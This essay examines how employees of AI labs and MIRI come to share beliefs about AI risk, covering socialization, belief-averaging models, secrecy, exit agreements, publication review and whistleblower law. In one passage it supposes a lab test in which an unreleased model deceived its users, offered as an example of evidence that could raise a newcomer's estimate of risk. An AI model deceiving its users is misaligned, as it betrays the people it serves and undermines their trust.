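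In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, Van Maanen and Schein (1977) theorize that how an organization treats newcomers affects what they become. Some organizations train recruits as a group, away from the real work, and give them experienced colleagues to imitate. According to the theory, recruits trained this way tend to do the job much as their predecessors did. Other organizations leave recruits to learn on the job, often individually. The result then depends on whom they happen to learn from, and if those colleagues all think alike, the recruits probably will too.

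In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers used more structured socialization methods identified more with the organization and made fewer changes to how they did their jobs. Epstein's study shows that a looser approach doesn't guarantee variety. She interviewed 13 supervisors in the engineering group of a computer firm that wanted creative individualists, and found them very similar because the firm hired for that personality.

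Newcomers have two obvious motives for adopting what colleagues show them. Not knowing what others expect of them is unpleasant, so they look for information, and they also want their colleagues to accept them. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 183 samples of newcomers. Those who felt more accepted were more satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of 0.42) and thought less about leaving (−0.27). Those whose colleagues undermined them felt much less accepted and were less clear about their roles.

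Agreeing with colleagues is one way to win acceptance, so these results make conformity plausible. But they don't measure it, because the pooled studies covered things like job satisfaction and clarity about the role, not what newcomers believed about the outside world.

In *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Schein traced his interest in the subject to the Commun
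indoctrination of prisoners in the Korean War, which reminded him of what some American corporations did with new graduates. He and his colleagues then studied their own business school. Senior executives taking courses there consistently opposed government intervention in business, while the faculty favored it. While at the school, students moved away from the attitudes of business and toward those of the faculty in many areas. They may have learned from their teachers, trusted them, or wanted their approval.

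### Learning, deferring and conforming

People who join an AI lab may change their beliefs because they learn something, defer to their colleagues, or conform. Suppose a newcomer's estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 15% in her first year. She may have learned something, such as the result of a test in which an unreleased model deceived its users, which would have raised her estimate even if a stranger had shown it to her. She may be deferring to colleagues who have spent years on evidence she hasn't examined herself. Or she may be conforming, because her colleagues treat 5% as naive and she wants to stay on good terms with them.

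Deferring to colleagues is often sensible, just as it is with a doctor, but it can mislead a newcomer when her colleagues have deferred too. If nine of them took their estimate from the tenth, she thinks she has heard ten opinions when she has heard one. Conforming may not change her private view, in which case it only widens the gap between what she believes and what she says. But someone who repeats an estimate of 15% often enough may come to believe it.

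A researcher's reasons for changing her estimate would help show whether she learned something, deferred to her colleagues' judgment, or conformed. If she learned something, she can usually say what it was, though at a lab it may well be confidential. If she deferred, she should reconsider on finding out that her colleagues all copied one person. If she conformed, that discovery gives her no reason to reconsider, but she might drift back toward her old estimate after moving to a workplace where people share it.

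### A newcomer at 5% among colleagues at 25%

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of mutual influence, in which each member of a group repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everybody's. Imagine a newcomer who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and joins a team whose members all say 25%. Every quarter she moves a fifth of the remaining way toward them, while they stay where they are:

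> new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (25% − old estimate)

She is at 9% after one quarter, 12.2% after two and about 17% after a year. After two years she is at about 22%.

Suppose she also keeps in touch with friends outside the lab who still say 5%. If she gives their views as much weight as her colleagues', she moves a fifth of the way toward each group every quarter, but if she gives them half as much, she moves only a tenth of the way toward her friends.

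| Time since joining | Listens only to colleagues | Friends count half as much | Friends count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One year | 17% | 15% | 14% |
| Two years | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Long run | 25% | 18% | 15% |

The friends make little difference in the first year, and it would be hard to detect in a small survey. They matter much more later. Without them, she ends up agreeing fully with her colleagues at 25%, but if her friends influence her as much as her colleagues do, she stops halfway, at 15%. She also stops at 15% if she returns every quarter to the argument that originally led her to 5% and gives it as much weight as her colleagues' opinion. But friends at other labs who say 25% would only bring her to 25% faster.

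By the same arithmetic, alarmed people would become calmer. A newcomer who arrived at 60% and listened only to these colleagues would fall to 39% after a year and 31% after two.

One feature of the model should worry anyone who hopes that agreement reflects evidence. The colleagues need not have said anything new since her first week. If she were deferring sensibly, she would take their 25% into account once, move as far as she thought it justified, and then wait for news. In the model she moves every quarter because she hears the same number again. (A gradual change could still be reasonable if it took her a year to find out how far she could trust them.)

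In a fast-growing company, the recruits also influence the veterans. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) summarizes an account by the software developer Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI and says it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in little more than a year. If 1,000 employees who put the risk from AI at 25% were joined by 2,000 recruits who put it at 5%, and everyone gave all 3,000 views equal weight, they would all end up at about 12%, with the veterans having moved further than the recruits.

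### What lab staff hear from one another

OpenAI's staff used to vote every year on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would arrive. The vote showed newcomers what their colleagues believed. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that employees mostly saw it as a fun way to bond. Half of them bet on AGI within 15 years, at a time when AI researchers still argued about whether it was possible at all. But their estimates differed widely, so working and voting together had not led them to agree on a date.

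OpenAI's employees shared a mission statement, and the company's charter had taken on a "quasi-religious quality", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Yet in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, Hao recalls people joking that every employee would give a different answer when asked what AGI was and what the company was trying to do. A newcomer could learn to repeat the mission without adopting any particular belief about the danger of AI.

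By 2025, OpenAI staff communicated mostly on Slack, and French-Owen estimated that he received about ten emails in his whole time there, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*. He found that many people worked on safety, but they focused more on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons than on AI systems that seek power. An OpenAI researcher who works on existential risk said in an online discussion that the company encourages safety research that also makes its models more capable, and that colleagues are usually confused when the researcher describes *not* advancing capabilities as a virtue.

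A company's vocabulary seems a likely way to change employees' minds without anyone arguing about extinction. After a year of hearing "safety" used in OpenAI's sense, a recruit could conclude that the company works hard on safety. That conclusion might be true in OpenAI's sense of the word, but it would also make the danger of extinction feel better managed than it is.

The 2025 interviews about automating AI research showed that staff at some labs do discuss the larger danger. At Anthropic, a newcomer will probably hear the argument Coxon reported, that the most responsible lab should get there first.

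Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about the culture of the people building AI, held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers. She told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that she had asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea, and most expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. Sun calls this a "quiet consensus".

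Lab employees agreed less about why they were building superintelligence. The more common answer was that AI done right would end disease and make everyone rich. Many also thought that somebody would build superintelligence regardless of what they did. A worried Anthropic employee, for example, might reason that quitting the race would just leave it to OpenAI, xAI and Google.

People at several labs make the same forecast about jobs, so they can't all have learned it from one employer, but they might have learned it from their social circle. Sun's interviewer described AI people who live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, and Sun thought this insularity helped explain their distance from the public. Friends from that circle would do little to keep a newcomer's estimate at 5%. But these researchers also work with the newest models every day, which may better explain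 their forecast about which jobs the models can do.

### Secrecy and separate teams

French-Owen called OpenAI "a very secretive place" and could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Secrecy like this weakens outside influence where it would be most useful. An employee can argue with her friends about AI in general, but if her estimate of AI risk depends on how an unreleased model behaved in a test, only colleagues can tell her that she has misread the result.

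Colleagues may not know about the test either. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* quotes French-Owen as writing that there was "no single OpenAI experience", because teams differed a lot in culture and research, product and sales staff worked to very different time horizons. Even people who care about the same issue can form different impressions. The OpenAI researcher who works on existential risk wrote that nobody had ever objected to their publishing on the subject. A former colleague replied that they had met such objections on several projects, and the researcher accepted that they had probably been lucky.

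When each team sees only part of the evidence, a company can underestimate a danger even if every team reasons well. Suppose four teams each start by giving the danger a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. Each then finds a different warning sign, independent of the others, that should double the odds. Every team moves to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Someone who knew about all four signs would double the odds four times, to 16 to 19, or about 46%.

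If the teams met and averaged their estimates, as people do in DeGroot's model, they would all stay at 10%, because averaging doesn't account for each team having a different reason. To combine those reasons, they would have to tell one another what they had found. The teams could overlook four reassuring results in the same way and stay too worried.

This could partly explain why Marks found senior staff at Anthropic more concerned. Someone who reads reports from all four teams could reasonably estimate 46% while everyone below them estimates 10%, without differing in temperament or courage. If so, junior staff who come to share their managers' estimate are sometimes right to do so, even if they can't say why.

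### Colleagues who never converge

OpenAI's leaders split in November 2023 despite years of working together. The board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days. According to Big Think's description of Hao's book *Empire of AI*, nobody disputed the founding goal of AGI that benefits humanity. Altman's side thought only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build it, while the other side thought private capital would get in the way. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by Hao and Charlie Warzel, also points to deep disagreement over commercial speed and safety, according to Willison's summary. Altman's side won, and Leike and others later left. If the remaining leaders agree more now, persuasion may have had little to do with it.

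Less senior staff also disagree in public. After an OpenAI employee published a post supporting a ban or pause on AI development, one person replied that they opposed both measures but defended the employee's freedom to argue for them, which they called important for every lab. Another, who felt good about advancing capabilities at OpenAI, considered dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity but called the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny". Google DeepMind's alignment team was also split over Yudkowsky's arguments.

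People who speak up like this are unusual. The OpenAI researcher who works on existential risk says so too, and expects fewer promotions and less respect for ignoring local incentives. So their independence shows that a lab can tolerate dissent, but not how an average recruit responds to the same pressures.

The average recruit may not hear much about extinction. The OpenAI employee who described colleagues for whom work is just a job also thought no taboo was needed to explain why they leave deep disagreements unresolved. DeGroot's newcomer changes her estimate only because she keeps hearing her colleagues' estimate, so she would stay at 5% on a team where nobody mentions the subject. According to Fortune (2024), hundreds of people joined OpenAI after it launched ChatGPT, often from product, sales and marketing, and many of them probably work on teams like that. The employees' accounts would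 all be consistent with a strong effect on a safety team and almost none in sales.

Hardly any of this evidence follows the same people over time. Ashforth and Saks did so for six months, but they asked about jobs rather than beliefs, and the accounts from inside the labs don't record what people thought before they joined. OpenAI's annual vote on when AGI would arrive could have provided a record of how employees' views changed. With each person's answers and starting date, the company could have checked whether new employees' views moved toward those of longer-serving staff, or whether everyone's views shifted together when the news changed. However, people can change their minds about when AGI will arrive without becoming more or less afraid of it.

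## Shared belief at MIRI and nearby rationalist organizations

MIRI has publicly explained its plans for more than twenty years. Its posts show when the organization's view changed and sometimes who joined or left around the same time, though they don't record what each employee believed. For each change, one can ask whether staff changed their minds or new people replaced them.

MIRI developed alongside the rationalist community, a network of people who try to reason more accurately, many of them readers of Yudkowsky's essays. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a neighboring nonprofit in Berkeley, teaches reasoning at workshops and has helped MIRI find recruits.

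### From a research agenda to a call for a halt

Around 2003, MIRI stopped trying to accelerate AI and turned to the alignment problem. In 2014 it published its first technical agenda, which was fairly hopeful. According to the summary in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the researchers believed that theoretical work done then could make it easier to align smarter-than-human systems later. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, left Google to join MIRI in 2014.

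In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research to find a more transparent alternative to the machine learning methods behind today's AI. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) invited programmers to join and called it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion about alignment in time.

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and he thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took too much time. He expected that under this policy MIRI would get less feedback from other scientists, have fewer chances to try out possible recruits, and find it harder to show donors that its work deserved support.

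Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether his team had carried it out badly, the theory was flawed, or the problem was too hard. Only the last would be a reason for everyone else to worry, and outsiders couldn't judge which explanation was right because they hadn't seen the work. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other people's proposals, as they had been before their own project failed.

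The tone then quickly became more pessimistic. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't actually see a way out through hard work alone." On April 1, 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) calls the announcement ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that it was obvious that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem.

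In 2023, MIRI made research a lower priority than policy and public communication, a change it explained at the start of 2024. GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, but the public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than the staff expected. The change came from growing pessimism about alignment research and growing hope for an agreement between governments, both described in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

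In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. By mid-2026, MIRI was publishing AI news and commentary every day and campaigning for a global halt, according to its *Announcing* (2026). In October, Soares said on a podcast that he thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left, according to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026).

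Between 2018 and 2023, each time MIRI reported a change in its view of alignment research, it had become more pessimistic. Someone who weighs evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will change their view, because if they could, they would have changed it already. The run of disappointments may be bad luck, or the early hope may have been too high, which would be unsurprising in a post meant to attract recruits.

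Soares's savings may be further evidence of this. He told the podcast that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, so he must have stopped around 2016. If AI was already the reason, his private view was bleak when he wrote the hopeful 2018 post. Someone can think a project is worth joining and still expect it to fail. Some of the apparent hardening may therefore be MIRI's leaders saying more plainly what they already thought.

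### Who changed their minds, and who left

Yudkowsky and Soares stayed at MIRI through all the changes since 2014, so its new positions reflect a change in their views, or at least in how openly they state them. Much of the rest of the staff turned over.

The 2017 research needed engineers as well as mathematicians, and Soares wrote that MIRI could relax its earlier demand for an "extremely close fit" in research taste. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports three new research staff since the previous fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer. When the project failed in 2020, some of the people working on it left, some tried to rescue it, and others moved to different experiments.

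Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, worked at MIRI in 2020. Hubinger's public estimate of "more than 10%" could be consistent with Soares's, but the two have drawn very different conclusions about where to work. Buck Shlegeris, who helped with MIRI's recruiting in 2018, went on to lead Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Both Hubinger and Shlegeris still take the danger seriously, but working at MIRI evidently didn't commit people to its later strategy.

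In 2024 MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, which had continued the theoretical work of the first agenda. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. Scott Garrabrant and others from the team planned to continue as independent researchers. They left because MIRI no longer wanted to house that kind of work, so their departure is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought AI was.

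At least one employee openly opposed the new priorities. In a note to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, this person argued that MIRI was better at research than at public campaigning, and expected more from persuading lab leaders and scientists than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years. Someone who read the update online worried that MIRI might have recruited its existing staff partly for their optimism about solving alignment.

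MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training new people, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). In *MIRI Newsletter 124*, Stewart (2025) welcomed a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council and a data scientist who had contributed to research at Epoch. Anyone who applied by then knew that MIRI was campaigning for a halt. Current staff probably agree with MIRI's position more than the 2020 staff would have, even if nobody has persuaded anyone to change their mind.

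But turnover can't explain the alarm itself. The five MIRI employees who gave such high estimates in Bensinger's survey did so in early 2021, when MIRI's official strategy was still to look for a technical solution. They were more pessimistic than their jobs required, and MIRI adopted a strategy that fit their views about two years later, when it made public warnings its priority.

MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Soares mentioned "significant uncertainty and disagreement" about this inside MIRI in 2018. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was nine years away and the mean was 14.6 years, with one person forecasting 52.

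### Curzi's and Taylor's accounts

In October 2021, Zoe Curzi published an essay about her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area nonprofit that studied psychology and ways to change society. Its staff shared some social circles with people at AI risk organizations, though Leverage wasn't one itself. Curzi described a group whose members lived and worked together and believed they had a rare chance to save the world. In sessions called debugging, members questioned one another at length about their private thoughts, and the questioner could also be a supervisor. Some members came to fear that others were harming them by psychic means. Curzi reported lasting symptoms of trauma, and said that when the group broke up, members came under pressure to sign an agreement that discouraged them from criticizing it.

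A few days later Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote on the forum LessWrong that most of what people found troubling about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. MIRI too had talked of a plan to save the world. She said it had a policy against researchers asking one another about their work, and that she was discouraged from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion might bring it sooner. Nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement. She had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and was hospitalized, and she thought the atmosphere had contributed to it.

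MIRI's secrecy and the fear behind it are undisputed. Soares wrote in 2018, three years before Taylor's post, that many MIRI researchers, himself included, "flinch away from having insights" if they haven't worked out whether an idea could help someone build dangerous AI. He presented secrecy as the cure, arguing that people can think freely when they know their ideas will stay private, but Taylor experienced it as part of the problem. Both could be right if secrecy relieved the people inside a project and isolated those outside it.

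The argument was mostly about causes and the comparison with Leverage. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, blamed a circle of Taylor's friends who were themselves critical of MIRI. He later added that a central figure in this circle disagreed with his account. Some people who had worked at CFAR said the comparison with Leverage didn't fit what they had seen. Yudkowsky rejected any suggestion that people should defer to his reasoning, because he thought such deference went against everything he had written.

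Responses to Curzi's account also differed. Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, published a letter expressing sympathy for people who had suffered there, while a former colleague who writes as Cathleen defended the group's attempt to do something difficult. An outsider can reasonably accept what Curzi and Taylor say happened to them, but can't tell from their essays how typical it was, since neither essay is a survey of staff.

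In 2019, about two years after leaving MIRI, Taylor published a blog post called *The AI Timelines Scam*, which argued that people have incentives to predict AGI soon because such predictions attract money and attention. She had evidently not adopted the view of the people around her for good. Its influence may have faded after she left, or she may have reconsidered it. AI has since advanced so fast that the short forecasts look better than she allowed, even if the incentives she described were real.

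In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a very critical essay on the rationalist community, Duncan (2026) argues that the community's history matters now that people who came out of it are asking the public to trust them on AI. That history does matter if the public has to take their agreement on faith, but much less if outsiders can check the argument themselves.

### Readers, housemates and secrets

Soares's 2018 advice to potential recruits shows how much persuasion could happen before MIRI paid anyone. He wrote that many people at first find MIRI's outlook "weird/silly/wrong", and that some come to agree after months or years of its "slowly rubbing off on them". He suggested that readers who thought this might happen to them read two of Yudkowsky's books or his Harry Potter novel, attend CFAR's workshops, or just spend time with people in or near MIRI. He added that the change should come about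 because MIRI was right, not because "we all got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas".

Someone who had been tricked would feel just as sure that MIRI was right. Those who read the books and remained unconvinced mostly went elsewhere, so MIRI's staff can't tell from their own experience how persuasive the arguments are. MIRI and CFAR ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. Shlegeris admitted only people he judged to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring standard, and participants spent part of the time on rationality and AI risk, so selection and socialization overlapped almost completely.

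A shared background does more to explain the belief that AI could kill everyone than to explain MIRI's particular answer to that danger. In November 2026, Alexander criticized campaigners who mainly want lab employees to stop work and raise the alarm on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, attacked Alexander's argument at length, though both writers support a global pause. They share the community's premises and many of its readers but disagree about what a worried engineer should do.

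During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small quarantine groups outside the city. MIRI reported that research felt faster there, and that the biggest change to come out of it was the decision to turn away from its main research program. Friendship didn't lock the group into its old plan, even though people who live with their colleagues might be expected to protect a shared project. But the researchers changed course together, which could have resulted from candid argument or from a mood that spread among them.

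Secrecy probably helped shield MIRI's views from outside criticism. People at MIRI who had seen the private research might have had excellent reasons to become more pessimistic, but donors and newspaper readers had to take those reasons on trust.

### Do MIRI's incentives favor alarm?

In an online argument about AI companies, one participant put Yudkowsky's salary at $600,000 a year and Soares's at $235,000. The participant argued that if the two announced that the risk of extinction was very low, MIRI would lose its donations and both would probably lose their jobs. Because their experience transferred poorly to other work, the participant added, they depended on people being afraid of AI. The participant thought the accusation of being influenced by money fits MIRI as well as it fits AI entrepreneurs, but didn't claim to know that it was true of Yudkowsky or Soares.

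Others replied that the incentive was weak because Soares is a former Google engineer who could go back to industry. One person who replied put starting pay for an OpenAI safety researcher at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Yudkowsky wrote that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to speak or change his mind. He also wrote that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. The first time, in 2001, he told its main donor, who had been paying for faster progress toward AI, that alignment might be a problem.

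Yudkowsky worried about the dangers of AI before anyone paid him to, and he put his income at risk by saying so. Soares gave up a job at Google to work on the problem. This is good evidence against the claim that money produced their beliefs, but weaker evidence against the claim that money or reputation sustains them, because a person can form a view honestly at 22 and find at 45 that their friends, income and standing all depend on it.

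Critics complain that MIRI has held its view despite too much contrary evidence. One commenter on MIRI's communications strategy post objected that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and had mocked the neural networks that succeeded instead. The prediction about method was wrong, but the conclusion stayed the same. MIRI has a reasonable defense, because Soares argued in 2018 that AI would be more dangerous if it came from brute-force methods that nobody can interpret, as it largely has. Still, if both routes to AI lead to the same conclusion, it is fair to ask what development would have made MIRI less worried.

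MIRI's funding history doesn't fit the simple explanation that it raises alarm because doing so is profitable. In 2020, when MIRI was still doing research, it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, more than two-thirds of that year's reported support. It then told donors that its main project had failed. Annual spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022 and had recovered to about $7.1 million by 2025, still below the 2020 peak. Before its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI said it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work. Donors gave just over $1.8 million by the deadline, which even with $1.6 million in matching funds was far short of the $6 million target. Producing and promoting the book also cost far more than it brought in for MIRI.

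A sceptic could answer that the new strategy saved MIRI even if it didn't enrich it. After 2020, MIRI's leaders could have decided that others were better placed to solve alignment and closed the organization. Instead, they concluded that nobody was likely to solve it in time, which left MIRI with something important to do and made its own failure less embarrassing. This bias is more plausible than greed, but it doesn't explain why they were already pessimistic about other people's research when they still had hopes for their own.

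Incentives also differed within MIRI. The Agent Foundations researchers had unusual skills and few other potential employers, so by the participant's reasoning they had the most to lose, while the former White House official could presumably find policy work elsewhere. But the researchers' jobs depended on the belief that theory could still help, and they lost those jobs because MIRI grew more pessimistic.

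Since then MIRI's funding has become more closely tied to its message. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy, soon gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together the gifts would cover more than a year and a half of MIRI's projected spending. Moskovitz's money had also supported MIRI when it did research, so he may not mind another change of direction. The 195 people who donated for the first time in the 2025 fundraiser might mind, because MIRI was already calling for a halt when they gave.

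## Contracts, publication review and other rules on what staff may say

MIRI's researchers kept their results secret largely because they feared helping someone build dangerous AI. Companies also have commercial and legal reasons for secrecy, and they can enforce it with contracts and dismissals.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Current and former staff | When the information stops being secret |
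| Publication review | Current staff | When they leave |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Anyone who signs, often on leaving | On the date in the contract, if there is one |
| Limits before a share offering | The company and people who speak for it | Usually a few weeks after trading starts |

Confidentiality agreements mostly stop people from giving the reasons for their views. An employee can tell a reporter that she puts the chance of extinction at 20%, but she can't describe the test of an unreleased model that led her to that figure. Non-disparagement agreements stop people from criticizing the company. Someone who has signed one can argue at length that AI is dangerous, but can't say that their former employer is handling the danger badly. Surveys of risk estimates would mostly miss this gap between what people think and what they say.

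### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

OpenAI asked departing staff to agree to stay silent or risk losing pay they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Many companies instead offer extra money for silence, so people who refuse are no worse off than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. He described the terms to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who published them that May.

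Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and were signed by executives, including him. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it released them from the promise, unless the agreement also bound the company. According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could have kept people quiet, because nobody who signed could know that the company wouldn't carry it out.

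Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024. He wrote that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic had begun removing them in June, and that it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. He added that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had. Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic before joining DeepMind, replied that his agreement explicitly forbade him to disclose its existence or its terms. McCandlish's promise not to enforce the terms didn't clearly cover complaints about anything other than safety, so a cautious person whose complaint was only partly about safety might still have kept quiet.

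### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wouldn't help them much because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them weren't illegal.

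They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to forbid criticism of the company over risk, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. To let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. To let staff discuss their concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

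The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide alone that the other channels had failed. The employee could be wrong, or publish something useful to a rival or a hacker. To limit this problem, the letter made the right to publish depend on whether the company had set up an adequate anonymous channel. But without the fourth commitment, the company controls the evidence, and outsiders may hear a warning they cannot check.

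### Publication review and Tom Cunningham's exit

Under publication review, an employee shows a paper or post to colleagues before publishing it, and the reviewers can approve it, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. They may check for trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but they may also consider how the work will make the company look. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on policy, gave publishing limits as one reason for leaving the company in October 2024. He had helped write versions of its rules and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but found that the company's had "become too much", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

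Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025 and, in a farewell message to colleagues, described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported this in December 2025, citing unnamed sources who said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harms, such as lost jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reported that at least one other member of the team had left.

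Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff on Slack that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was also putting AI into the world. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the economics team had grown since the company hired its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who Gizmodo noted was known for damage control. The researchers' boss therefore answered to an executive responsible for the company's reputation, though that doesn't prove that anyone blocked a paper for being unflattering.

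Kwon's argument has some merit, because a company that causes a problem arguably should do more than describe it. But it's a poor reason to delay a finding, since governments and workers could be preparing while the company looks for a solution.

Publication review can mislead the public even if every researcher is candid. Suppose a team completes 20 studies, of which ten find that AI raises productivity and ten find that it destroys jobs. If reviewers approve nine of the first group and three of the second, nine of the 12 published papers (75%) will report good news. Each author may truthfully tell an outsider that their paper reflects their views, but the outsider would still get the wrong idea of what the team had found.

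A lab that presents itself as the one that warns people could have the opposite bias. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has often said that AI could eliminate many office jobs, so a study that found large job losses would probably embarrass Anthropic less than it would OpenAI.

### Personal posts and share offerings

Staff can speak much more freely on social media. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes "largely freewheeling policies" that let top researchers post about the AI race on X and attack rivals. Curi attributes this partly to the shortage of such researchers, since a company that paid a fortune to hire one doesn't want to lose them over a post. If so, staff who are easier to replace, such as junior analysts, will have less freedom to speak, even if the written policy is the same for everyone.

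Researchers often add that they are speaking in a personal capacity, as Samuel Marks did when he wrote that senior Anthropic staff were the most concerned. The disclaimer makes clear that the company hasn't adopted the statement, but the employee is still bound by their contract, and a manager can still hold the statement against them.

The planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic will bring stricter limits. US securities law restricts what a company may say to stir up interest in its shares before investors have the official prospectus. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus. Lawyers will worry about any statement that contradicts the prospectus, so they may well ask all staff to say less, even though most safety researchers don't speak for their company on financial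 matters and a post about human extinction is unlikely to promote its shares. The simplest safe course for employees would be to repeat the risks as the prospectus describes them, which would make the staff sound more unanimous than before.

### What whistleblower law protects

California passed SB 53, the main American law on whistleblowers at AI companies, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act to California's attorney general, federal authorities or internal compliance officers (Digital Policy Alert, *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*).

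Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee who reported monthly updates and share summaries with officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If an employee sues and wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's lawyers (bill summary, CalMatters).

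The law protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers such a risk may not qualify. It also covers only specific dangers, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An employee's opinion that the whole race to build superintelligence is reckless is probably too general to count. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure reporting channel but thought the protections fell short.

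SB 53 therefore does little to narrow the gap between private and public views, because it protects reports to the attorney general but not newspaper interviews. The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further and can protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. British law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, covers reports of danger to health or safety even when nobody has broken the law, and it also protects public statements in limited circumstances.

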